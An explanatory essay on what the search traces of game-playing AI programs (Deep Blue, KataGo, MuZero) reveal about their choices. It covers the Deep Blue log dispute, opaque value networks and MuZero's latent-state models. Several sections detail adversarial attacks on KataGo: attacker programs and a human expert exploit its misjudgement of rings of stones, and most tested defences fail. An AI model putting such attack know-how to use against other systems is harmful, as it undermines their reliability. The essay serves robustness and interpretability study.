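| 10 | 3% | 35% |

If each predicted move has a 70% chance of being played once the moves before it have been, the game would follow even a very long line for only about 2.3 plies on average. At 90%, it would follow the line for about nine plies.

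A constant rate is too simple, because some lines consist of captures and checks with only one sensible reply, while others drift like the queen's tour above. Suppose that half of all lines are forced throughout and always come true, and that in the other half each ply is right 40% of the time. The first predicted ply is still right 70% of the time, but about 50% of six-ply lines come true instead of 12%. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to a particular line. An observer needs to know whether the alternatives at each ply were close in value. The line alone does not show this, but the scores of the other candidate moves can.

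Real rates also fall towards the thinly searched end of a line.

### Ponder hits and line stability

Many chess programs test their forecasts during play. While the opponent is thinking, the program assumes the predicted reply and searches the position that would follow, which programmers call pondering. If the opponent makes that reply (a "ponder hit"), the program keeps the work. Otherwise it starts a new search from the actual position. A program that ponders is acting on its forecast, but it risks only computing time that would otherwise go unused.

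The share of ponder hits would measure how often the opponent plays the first reply the agent predicted. Good data on this are lacking, and a single figure would mean little without details of the games. Two copies of one program should predict each other better than a program predicts a human. Forced recaptures also raise the rate, but predicting them takes little insight into the opponent. A ponder hit concerns only one ply by the opponent, so it cannot show whether the agent goes on to play its own next move in the predicted line.

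Only the second question bears on intention. A researcher could answer it by storing the line before each move, keeping only the cases in which the opponent replied as predicted, and counting how often the agent then played the next move of its line. Counting forced and quiet positions separately would show where the agent's intention can be inferred from its line. The researcher could also vary the length of the second search, since an agent with more time has more opportunity to depart from the line.

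We also lack good data on how often the main line changes as a search deepens, though individual cases, such as the Go output discussed earlier, show that it does. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that the main line changed many times during a single long search in Deep Blue's second game. People noticed these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how often such changes usually happen.

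### The Deep Blue logs

Deep Blue's long search became part of a public dispute over whether a person had chosen the program's moves. Kasparov had won the first game of the six-game match in New York and lost the second. The dispute was about two moves Deep Blue made as White in that second game, a pawn capture on b5 at move 36 and the bishop move to e4 at move 37.

White's more obvious option at move 36 was to bring the queen to b6 and attack Black's pawns. In notes that Albert Silver reproduces, grandmaster John Nunn gave a continuation in which White wins two pawns but Black advances a pawn to e4 and gets active play in return. Most chess programs of the time took the pawns. Deep Blue instead captured on b5, then blocked the advance by putting its bishop on e4.

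After the third game, Kasparov suggested that human players might have been making moves for the machine. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he could not understand how a program that could play the bishop move had missed an "easy" draw at the end of the same game. Kasparov had missed the draw too, and analysts had found that Black could have forced it by endless checks in the position where he resigned. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue could search deeply enough to see the consequences of the bishop move, but the drawing line ran a few plies beyond its search depth.

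Kasparov asked for the program's logs, but IBM did not publish them during the match. According to ChessBase's *Komodo 8*, IBM released the complete set in 2000, in a raw version and a more readable one that listed the search depth, the number of positions, the evaluation and the main line. Some of the material had circulated earlier, and by May 1998 people were already arguing about printouts from game 2. In reader comments on Albert Silver's article, a person posting as Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue, wrote that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match.

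Accounts of the search do not fully agree. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, five times its normal allowance, and that its original choice, the queen move to b6, "failed low", meaning that its score fell below the range the program had expected. Price (1998), in *Deep Blue*, told a similar story about the pawn capture one move earlier. His source was Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips and answered his questions after a talk. White could have played the queen to b6 on either move, which may explain the confusion. Neither account reproduces the log entries that would show which is correct.

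Hsu's answers also show how a main line can mislead. The chess programmer Amir Ban had apparently concluded from the printouts that Deep Blue considered the pawn capture for less than a second. Hsu called this ridiculous. According to Price, he explained that Deep Blue's processors had been examining the capture alongside the queen move all the time, but that the capture reached the top of the list only when the program rejected the queen move at the last minute. A log that prints only the leading move would show the capture appearing suddenly, even though the program had been examining it throughout.

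Hsu did not know why the program had rejected the queen move, and he said he could not find out from the log. The log was fairly basic, and Deep Blue could not record what all its chess processors were doing. The match rules also kept him from using the terminal to investigate during the search. The surviving record of the match's most disputed decision may therefore show that the program changed its line but not why.

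According to comments under Benjamin's name, the program had every move it played as its principal variation just before playing it. This is the strongest claim for the logs as evidence of where the moves came from. If the logs are authentic, it is good evidence that no operator replaced the program's choice with another move. A mismatch at move 36 or 37 would have supported Kasparov's suspicion. Another commenter replied that IBM could have added the moves to the logs before printing them. The text of a log cannot rule that out, so its value as evidence depends on who held it between the game and its release.

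Even an authentic log does not rule out other kinds of human influence. According to the same comments under Benjamin's name, the team changed the program between games, as the rules allowed. A principal variation can show that the program ranked a move first, but not whether a grandmaster's recent adjustment caused that ranking. Adjusting the program between games is different from choosing a move during one, but both could produce the same line in the log.

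Albert Silver found that three later programs, Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, all chose the pawn capture. Komodo 8 also kept a strong advantage after the queen move, provided that White followed it with the bishop move to e4 rather than simply taking pawns. This independent evidence shows that a program can choose Deep Blue's moves without human help, but not that Deep Blue did so with its 1997 hardware and evaluation.

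The choice was also sensitive to small differences in evaluation. Corbit's *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* quotes a user called bob, who reported that after 24 hours of search, one version of the program Crafty preferred the pawn capture and another preferred the queen move. The result depended on how each version weighed king safety against a pawn. If two versions of one program can disagree after a full day, another program's failure to find the capture would hardly prove that a person had intervened.

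Running Deep Blue again from the same position would have been a more direct test, but IBM retired the machine after the match. Reproducing the moves would have shown that Deep Blue could find them unaided, but a failure to reproduce them would have been harder to interpret, because parallel searches can differ from one run to the next.

IBM could have used a simpler safeguard during the match. Another post in *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch* argues that it should have shown the log in real time, on a web page or at least on monitors for observers on site. Witnesses could then have compared the main line with each move as the operator played it, and IBM could not have rewritten the log afterwards without contradicting what they had seen. The organisers would have had to hide the display from Kasparov, because it would have shown him which replies the program expected.

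## When the evaluation at the end of each line cannot be read

Even a live display of Deep Blue's log would not have explained why the program ranked one line first. For that, witnesses would have needed its evaluation function. Any search that stops before the end of the game has this limit, and it is more severe when a neural network supplies the evaluations. The argument has three steps:

1. A search prefers one move to another mainly because of the values at the ends of the lines beneath them.
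2. Unless a line reaches the end of the game, its last value is an estimate from the value network, which outputs a number without any grounds for it.
3. The search trace therefore explains the program's choice only relative to numbers that remain unexplained.

Suppose a program chooses move A over move B because A's line ends in a position valued at +0.6 and B's ends in one valued at +0.2. The trace identifies both positions, and an observer can work out that the program would choose B if A's value fell below +0.2. But the observer cannot tell from the trace whether the +0.6 reflects a real advantage, such as a trapped piece, or a mistake by the network.

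The first step includes the word "mainly" because the priors also steer an MCTS program. This doesn't weaken the argument, since the priors come from the policy network and also lack stated grounds. Programs that search with the real rules at least reach genuine positions, whereas a learned model can introduce further errors.

An observer who doesn't know the grounds for the program's scores can still use the scores to predict its next move, even if they are wrong, because the program acts on them. The grounds matter when the observer asks why the program prefers a line, or whether the line will turn out as well as its score suggests.

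### Hand-written and neural evaluations

A hand-written evaluation can be taken apart. The table gives invented scores, in pawns, for the positions at the ends of two lines.

| Term | End of line A | End of line B |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.0 | +1.0 |
| King safety | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Threats | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Total | +1.0 | +0.7 |

The terms show that a program with this evaluation prefers A because A has a much safer king, even though it is a pawn worse than B. An observer can also test this explanation. If a programmer cut the weight on king safety by 30%, the totals would be +0.79 for A and +0.82 for B, and the program would choose B.

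The evaluation in Stockfish 8, the 2016 version, could be read feature by feature. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes how a sub-function for a feature such as threats scored White and Black separately, took the difference and adjusted it for the phase of the game. Stockfish has since replaced this evaluation with a neural network.

Anyone who reads the code of a hand-written evaluation can see what it leaves out. The list of terms doesn't justify their weights, and the evaluation can still be badly wrong. If no term covers a pattern, the program can account for that pattern only by searching far enough to reach its consequences.

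A value network computes its evaluation through many layers of arithmetic on unnamed numbers. Nothing in its design separates king safety from material, so there is no list of evaluation terms to read. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis on systems of learning agents, states that researchers have only a limited understanding of what AlphaZero has learned and why it makes its decisions. It describes this as a particular problem in positions where the program plays badly.

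Chess and Go involve no dice or hidden cards, so under perfect play every position is already a win, a draw or a loss. An evaluation of 70% therefore describes the network's uncertainty. David Wu, who created KataGo, makes this point in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* when discussing his collection of analysed openings for 9×9 Go. Some side lines in the collection have win rates of about 70%, so KataGo has not solved them, because a solved position would have an exact value.

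### How an average can hide a refutation

In MCTS, even a correct evaluation can disappear into an average. Suppose a search has collected 100 evaluations beneath a move. Ninety-nine are +0.9, and one, after a reply that wins for the opponent, is −1. The mean is

(99 × 0.9 − 1) / 100 = 0.88

An observer who reads only the mean sees an excellent move. If the opponent can force the position valued at −1, the move loses.

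If the search continues, it will normally correct this, because it keeps returning to the winning reply. If each of those visits also yields −1, the move's mean falls below 0.5 after 27 visits to the reply, at which point a rival move with a mean of 0.5 would overtake it, and below zero after 90. The danger is greatest when the search finds the refutation shortly before it stops, or finds it so deep in the tree that other lines dilute its effect on the mean at every ply.

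An observer with the whole tree can look for such cases by finding the position with the worst evaluation beneath each move and searching again from there. Many of these will be false alarms, because a single low value may be the network's error, which is why AlphaZero averages evaluations.

None of this helps if the network also misjudges the position after the refutation. All 100 evaluations are then +0.9, further visits leave the mean at +0.9, and the tree contains no low value for an observer to find.

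### The weakness in KataGo

The best-studied failure of this kind involves KataGo. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19×19. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. Most groups branch without forming a loop, but occasionally one closes into a ring around enemy stones. KataGo often treated such a ring as safe when the opponent was about to capture it.

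Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) exposed the weakness in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with a program trained only to beat KataGo. It beat KataGo even though it is a poor Go player in general. It ranked at about novice level on a public server and lost to a member of the team who was new to Go.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
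| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the attacker usually won even against a search this long. But with only 50 games, the true win rate behind the 72% could lie anywhere from about 58% to 84%, so the last two rows don't show how quickly extra search helps.

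One game shows how basic the error was. KataGo, with 1,600 visits per move, estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker slowly surrounded a ring of KataGo's stones. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that the team's Go expert thought a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing could save the ring.

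The same expert learned the method from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. So the weakness is a general pattern that a person can recognise, rather than one unusual sequence of moves.

### What KataGo's search trace would have contained

Wang and colleagues tracked each program's estimate of its chance of winning. KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then fell sharply, often one move before the opponent captured the ring. In some games it swung widely before settling on a loss. The attacking program's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, KataGo could remain confident many moves after its position had become hopeless.

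The team published results and win estimates but no analysis of the search trees, so we can only infer what the trees contained, though some of it follows from arithmetic. A 99% chance of winning corresponds to a value of 0.98 on a scale from −1 to +1. For 4,096 evaluations to average 0.98, at most 41 could have been certain losses, even if all the others were certain wins. If KataGo's reported estimate was the average from its search, almost the entire tree must have looked won.

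The principal variation in such a tree would probably have shown KataGo finishing the game comfortably, with the ring still on the board or with no move that threatened it. The moves in this line would have had high visit counts. A reader who checked every number against the search rules would have found no errors, because the search had processed the values correctly.

The trace would still have been good evidence about KataGo's next move. It would also have shown that KataGo was trying to keep a large lead, in the limited sense that these programs try to do anything. But it would have misled a reader about the outcome of that play and given no warning until too late.

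The likely explanation of the error came from outside the trace. In the *Go Magic* interview, Wu describes a rule of thumb for deciding whether an empty point inside a group protects the group from capture. The player counts how many of the four points diagonal to that empty point the opponent controls. The rule usually works for ordinary groups but fails for rings. Rings are rare in games KataGo plays against itself, so its network probably extends patterns from ordinary groups to cases where they don't hold. Wu says people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

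### More search

One reply to the argument from opaque values is that search corrects the network. With unlimited simulations, a program would follow every line to the end of the game and need no estimates. Shorter searches can also correct shallow errors. Wang and colleagues found another weakness in KataGo's network. When it played without search, it sometimes passed while behind under the scoring rules in use, which ended the game. Over 250 games, the value network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. With 32 visits per move, KataGo no longer made this mistake.

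Rings are harder. The team's expert chose ten positions from games KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each was the last position from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo then searched each position for longer.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo ranked a winning move first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
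| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

More search clearly helped, although the sample was small and the expert had picked positions with clear right and wrong moves. The losses in this set were against an earlier version of the attacker. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits per move, it did not find a winning move even with a billion visits.

The distance between the mistake and the capture explains part of the difference. In a sample of games against the shorter searches, the fastest capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance. When KataGo used ten million visits, the average was 8.4. Two extra moves can make a capture much harder to find. If each correct move received a tenth of the visits to the position before it, one visit in a million would reach the end of a six-move sequence, but only one in a hundred million would reach the end of an eight-move sequence.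 Real searches redistribute their visits as values change, but they do little of this when they misjudge the positions along the way.

An observer can play out a suspicious line and search again nearer its end. An experimental KataGo option, added in October 2025, makes this more useful. When a user steps forward through a line and the search finds a move it had missed, the option carries this discovery back to searches of earlier positions, according to KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). The user still has to choose the right line to explore, and may see no reason to suspect it in the trace of the original search.

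More search improves the evaluations but does not make them easier to interpret, because a deeper tree replaces the value at the end of each line with an average of values from later positions, which the same network also produces.

### Lines that end in facts

The argument does not apply when a line reaches the end of the game. In the forced mate described earlier, every branch ends in checkmate, so the tree of answers fully explains why White wins. For positions with few pieces, chess programs can also look up the exact result in a table.

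In Go, solvers can sometimes prove whether a single group will live. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) tested such solvers on problems from a book. In one problem, Black must save a group by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. One version of the solver proved the answer after examining 46,557 positions. An AlphaZero-style network badly misjudged the play, valuing one position at 0.99 for White and the next at −0.61 for Black. The study suggests that the pattern was too rare in the network's training data.

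Proofs of this kind cover only small areas of the board. According to Wu, the largest board on which anyone had rigorously solved Go was 5×5 or possibly 5×6, and a proof for 7×7 was probably infeasible. His own 7×7 analysis used months of computation and produced strong guesses instead of proofs. In the opening and middle of a 19×19 game, nearly every line in a search tree still ends in an estimate.

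A tree can also contain both lines that end in a finished game and lines that end in the network's estimate. If a program announces a win and every relevant branch ends in a finished game, an observer can rely on the result without trusting the network, but if even one branch that the opponent could choose ends in an estimate, the claim depends on that estimate. Standard output prints one score in both cases, unless the program marks a proven win separately.

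### Checking values against results

An observer can test a value network without being able to read it, by collecting all the positions to which it gives a 99% chance of winning and counting how many of those games the program wins. If the program wins about 99% of them, the estimates are well calibrated and deserve some trust, even though nobody knows what they are based on.

Such a test covers typical positions and may miss a rare, systematic error. Suppose it includes 100,000 positions that the network gives a 99% chance of winning, and ten of them contain a ring that the network misjudges. Ten additional losses would lower the measured win rate by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. But an opponent that steered every game towards such a ring would win nearly all its games.

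The choice of opponent also matters because KataGo's value network learns to predict the results of games between copies of KataGo. If both copies treat a ring of stones as safe, both may leave it alone, and the game may end as the network predicted. The result then confirms the estimate, even though a better opponent would have captured the ring.

A strong program's estimate that a player has a 99% chance of winning is based on strong play from both sides afterwards, which a person may be unable to supply. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap. He began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning, and won. But he had lost the first game with the same handicap, and many experts had thought he would do well to win even once.

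Comparing several programs is a useful check, but their errors may not be independent. The attacking program beat Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, in 8 of 132 games and Facebook's ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142, without having trained against either. It loses to human amateurs, so ordinary skill should not have won it any of these games. The team's expert also beat Leela Zero by capturing a ring. Programs trained in similar ways can therefore agree because they share a mistake.

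### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers began adding positions with rings to its training in December 2022. About 0.08% of its games against itself started from such positions, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. The change worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

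*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three kinds of defence. The first is training on positions with rings, which the researchers tested by attacking later KataGo networks trained this way. The second is repeated adversarial training, in which a version of KataGo and an attacker took turns adapting to each other over nine rounds. The third is a Go program built with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. They tried this because KataGo's older networks mostly pass information between neighbouring points. The table gives the best results they report for new attackers at high visit counts.

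| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers exploited rings, in different variations. The transformer had no special training against them and was weaker than KataGo, although it reached roughly top human level with 32,768 visits. Its failure makes it unlikely that the older type of network was the sole cause.

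Tseng and colleagues found that a program was easy to protect against any one fixed attack, and that new attacks were then harder to find. One attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version used 512 visits, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. The defended networks seem to have learned many particular rings without learning the general concept, which a human beginner can pick up from a few examples.

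Later work has reduced the problem further. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a network with only local layers to one that alternates local and transformer layers. Each played 720 games against the original attacker from openings in which a ring had already formed. The local network lost to the attack in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. Both were small networks trained on human games, and the study did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. Earlier defences had failed against newly trained attackers.

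KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but does not mention rings. Shin's match does not appear to have tested this weakness either, since the newspaper describes him winning the last game by calm play for territory. Wu says in the *Go Magic* interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". There are too many combinations of ring size, surrounding groups and available captures to cover with examples. Only new attacks on the 2026 networks could show how many gaps remain.

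These repairs make it less likely that a confident line in a search trace depends on a misjudged ring, but they don't give the reader a way to recognise the remaining cases.

### Changing the position to test the value

An observer can test an evaluation without reading it by changing something on the board and watching the output. If the change should make no difference but the program switches moves, the evaluation depends on something irrelevant.

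*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), by Lan and colleagues, applied this test to Go programs. It added one or two "meaningless" stones where they did not affect the game's outcome. In one example, KataGo with 50 simulations had correctly planned to play at E1 and kill a group of White's stones. With two such stones added, it preferred to save some of its own stones at E11, which would likely lose the game.

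Wang and colleagues raise two objections to treating this as evidence about real play. First, KataGo's network also takes in the recent moves, and the extra stones made it look as if KataGo had just played a poor move. Second, an opponent who could really force a bad move on KataGo would have easier ways to win. The searches were also short, and the study used KataGo with 800 visits to check that the added stones barely affected the chance of winning. The result is therefore better evidence about the network and short searches than about KataGo at full strength.

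The opposite failure occurs when a change should matter and the output stays the same. Tseng and colleagues found an attack in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits per move. In the discussion below *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, KataGo's developer reported that the network's raw outputs in such positions did not change when he switched to another version of the repetition rule, although the rule decided the game. He described the problem as a blind spot two or three moves deep in both the policy and the value, which explains why a longer search corrects this problem more easily than errors about rings.

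Some Go networks also produce an ownership map, which predicts who will control each of the board's 361 points at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to +1. In a game with a ring, Ju and colleagues could see that the local network had assigned the doomed stones to the wrong player, while the mixed network assigned them correctly. An observer with both this map and a 99% win estimate would at least know which groups the estimate depended on.

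*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) estimates the tension between different parts of the board by adding trial moves to the position and measuring how KataGo's map of predicted ownership shifts. The resulting profile of a game stayed much the same whether the main search used 20 visits or 200. That stability is useful, but it can't reveal an error that the network makes at every search length.

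The ownership map also does not give the reason for a value. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo learns to predict ownership because this speeds up training, and it does not use the prediction to choose moves. Ownership and value come from the same internal layers, so they will often share an error, but the value need not be a sum of the points on the map. Even a correct map would not show why the network predicts that a group will survive.

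### Looking for concepts inside the value network

Researchers can also look inside the network with a probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output). To test for king safety, for example, a researcher records the activations at one layer for many positions and a king-safety score for each position. If a weighted sum of the activations predicts the score in new positions, the layer carries information about king safety.

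*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* applied this method to positions from 100,000 games. Many of the concepts it tested for were sub-functions of Stockfish 8, so it was in effect searching a neural evaluation for the terms of a hand-written one. It found evidence of a broad range of human concepts in the network. It also examined how well such concepts predict AlphaZero's value output, which comes closest to supplying the list of terms that the network lacks.

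A list of concepts found by probing only approximates how the network evaluates a position. A probe shows that a layer contains certain information, but the network may not use that information to compute the value of a given position. A formula that predicts the value well on average can also fail in the unusual positions where an observer needs it. And the researcher must specify each concept in advance. Before 2022, nobody had reason to include "group that closes into a ring" on a list of Go concepts, so successful probes for the listed concepts would not have alerted an observer to a problem with such groups.

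Researchers can use a probe to test for a suspected gap. Ju and colleagues tested ladders, long zigzag chases in which one player tries to capture a few stones and the result may depend on a stone on the far side of the board. They froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict whether the stones would escape. On a balanced set of examples, the predictions were right 59% of the time for the local network and 80% for the mixed one. The local network therefore had little usable information about a tactic that human players find fairly simple.

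Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero without having to name them first, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and became better at solving others of the same kind. This is good evidence that people can learn some of a network's knowledge, even when chess has no existing term for it. It doesn't show that a given value depends on one of the extracted concepts, and four players are too few to show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

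Wang and colleagues examined the failure by comparing KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were similar up to the 25th layer, but at the 26th a few groups of numbers differed sharply. Training on positions with rings changed the same groups in a similar way, which suggests that they are involved in the error. The team knew which two positions to compare only because KataGo had already lost games to the attack.

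## When the agent searches inside a model it has learned

Researchers could set up any position from KataGo's tree on a board and look for the misjudged ring. MuZero searches inside a learned model, so its tree contains latent states instead of board positions. An observer can read the moves in MuZero's predicted line, but not the situations those states represent.

### The three functions

Schrittwieser and colleagues built the model from three functions, all neural networks that they trained together:

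s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations o into the latent state s⁰ at the root of the search. In Go these observations are the last eight board positions, and in Atari games they are the last 32 screen images with the actions that led to them. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next latent state. The prediction function f outputs move probabilities p and a value v, as AlphaZero's policy and value networks do. The index k is the number of imagined steps from the root.

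To look two plies ahead, the program computes s¹ from s⁰ and the first move, then s² from s¹ and the second move, and finally the value of s². Only s⁰ comes from a real position, and g produces every later state, so an error in s¹ carries over into s² and every state below it in the tree.

In training, the program runs the model five steps along the moves of a recorded game. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones and the predicted policies with the visit shares from search. It compares the predicted values with the result of the game or, in Atari, with the points that followed. The procedure never compares a latent state with a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

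### What the search trace contains

MuZero stores the same numbers for each move as AlphaZero, plus the predicted reward and the next latent state. A three-move principal variation in Go might therefore consist of three named points on the board, each with its numbers, and three latent states that a reader can't interpret.

An observer who knows the rules can play the three moves on a real board. This shows where the moves would lead, but not whether the latent states represent those positions. The observer also can't play out the line if it contains an illegal move, which can happen because MuZero checks legality only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy network having learned to give illegal moves very low probabilities.

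MuZero's search also doesn't treat the end of a game specially. It uses the value network's estimate even at checkmate, and may continue past it. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network to keep predicting the same result from there on. The exception in the previous section, that a line ending in a finished game can be evaluated without trusting the network, therefore doesn't apply to MuZero.

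### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model can work without reproducing its environment. They start from the Bellman update, the basic step in calculating values:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s,a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here π is a policy that chooses the action a in state s, s′ is the next state, v is a function that gives each state a number, γ is the discount and E denotes an average. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if both give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

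For example, suppose a move leads to position X, and a function rates positions X, Y and Z at 0.4. A model that wrongly predicts Y or Z still gives the correct update if it predicts the correct reward. If the set of functions also contains one that rates X and Z at 0.1 and Y at 0.7, predicting Y would give the wrong update for that function, but predicting Z would still give the correct update for both.

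Grimm and colleagues proved that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, and that only the true model is left when the sets include all policies and all functions. The class can shrink slowly. An environment with ten states and two actions has 180 free transition probabilities. By their bound, two independent policies and three independent functions may leave as many as 140 degrees of freedom, and it takes ten independent functions to remove them all.

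*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that such models can ignore parts of the environment that don't matter to the task. If two Go positions differed only in stones that could never affect the result or the choice of move, MuZero could give both the same latent state without making its predictions worse. But it doesn't have to discard anything, and predicting good moves for several turns in Go probably requires information about most of the board. Experiments are needed to find out how much the latent states retain.

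Even a latent state that retains everything may be hard to read. In *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed MuZero-style learning, in which an agent learns by predicting costs, on a simple class of control problems. If the cost is the squared length of the state vector, then (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−4, 3) all cost 25. Costs alone therefore can't determine which way the axes point, and a model trained to predict only one step ahead may use different axes before and after the step. Tian and colleagues suggest training over several steps, as MuZero does. Their proof covers linear systems, so it doesn't establish that MuZero has this problem, but the same number in two latent states along a line of play may not mean the same thing.

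### Decoding the latent states

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tried to make the latent states visible. They trained MuZero agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row on a 15×15 board), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each agent had a decoder, an extra network that turns a latent state back into a board or a screen image.

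When the current position was of a familiar kind, the decoded stones were accurate and the Atari images were roughly right, although the Breakout image lacked the ball and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred. In all five games, positions from early in training, which rarely came up for the final network, were decoded less accurately.

The images also deteriorated as the model ran further ahead. The boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, errors accumulated faster, especially in small moving objects such as the paddle, the ghosts and the ball. The decoded boards broadly followed the real ones even when the model had run from the first move of a game to the last. The Atari images followed the real screens only when the model had started from a real screen five steps earlier. Guei and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the model ran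 five steps ahead in training.

### Impossible moves and play after the end

A decoded search tree from Gomoku contains both ordinary and impossible positions. In one branch, a player puts a stone on an occupied point. In another, Black has already won, but the search continues and White also completes a row of five. The decoder drew the ordinary positions accurately, but its images of the impossible ones are blurred.

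Lines run past the end of the game more often in large searches and late in a game, when fewer legal moves remain. The moves past the end are worthless as a forecast, and nobody could intend to play them. Yet White's late row of five did not change the value, which still favoured Black. Guei and colleagues also ran the model for 100 steps past the end of 500 games and found that the values stayed accurate for about ten steps. The values can therefore guide the choice of move even when the line could not be played.

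### When averaging cancels errors

Guei and colleagues also asked how MuZero can play well when its imagined states are inaccurate. They compared the values the network gives to imagined states with those it gives to the real positions, first singly and then averaged over 15 or 30 steps. In Go, the averages were much closer than the single values, probably because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made little difference. The errors seemed to lean consistently in one direction, but they stayed within limits.

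This comparison follows only moves from actual games, whereas a search also tries moves that the agent would hardly ever play. It also can't detect an error that affects the network's values for both imagined and real positions, because it checks one against the other. If a network misjudged rings of stones as KataGo's did, its values for the imagined and real positions could agree perfectly.

The effect of longer searches on playing strength is a more direct test. With more simulations, the agents improved at Go and Gomoku and scored the same in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the model's errors had accumulated. The Go agent was small, but Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in long searches on the full-sized board, the original MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero, which used the real rules.

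A larger search isn't always better for someone reading the trace. In Breakout, the search beneath a move with 3,000 visits may have accumulated more error than the search beneath a move with 300.

### Where the model is accurate

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total reward those actions earned in the real game.

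Even for the agent's own way of playing, which had generated the training data, the predictions were nearly perfect only for very short sequences. The error grew steadily up to the five or ten steps used in training.

He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences. Models from early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later, clearly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and less so in Breakout. A search that uses such a model has little chance of finding a better policy.

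The prior limits the damage from the model's errors by steering the search towards moves the agent often plays, which are also the moves the model predicts well. To test this, He and colleagues replaced the prior with equal probabilities for all moves. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. Without the prior, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It had some success in Cart Pole, but did much worse than the same search with the real rules.

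Errors in the value network can have a similar effect. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, gave trained MuZero agents a search that tried all moves evenly, without the prior. Scores collapsed even when the search used the real game instead of the model, probably because the value network, too, is unreliable after moves the agent seldom makes.

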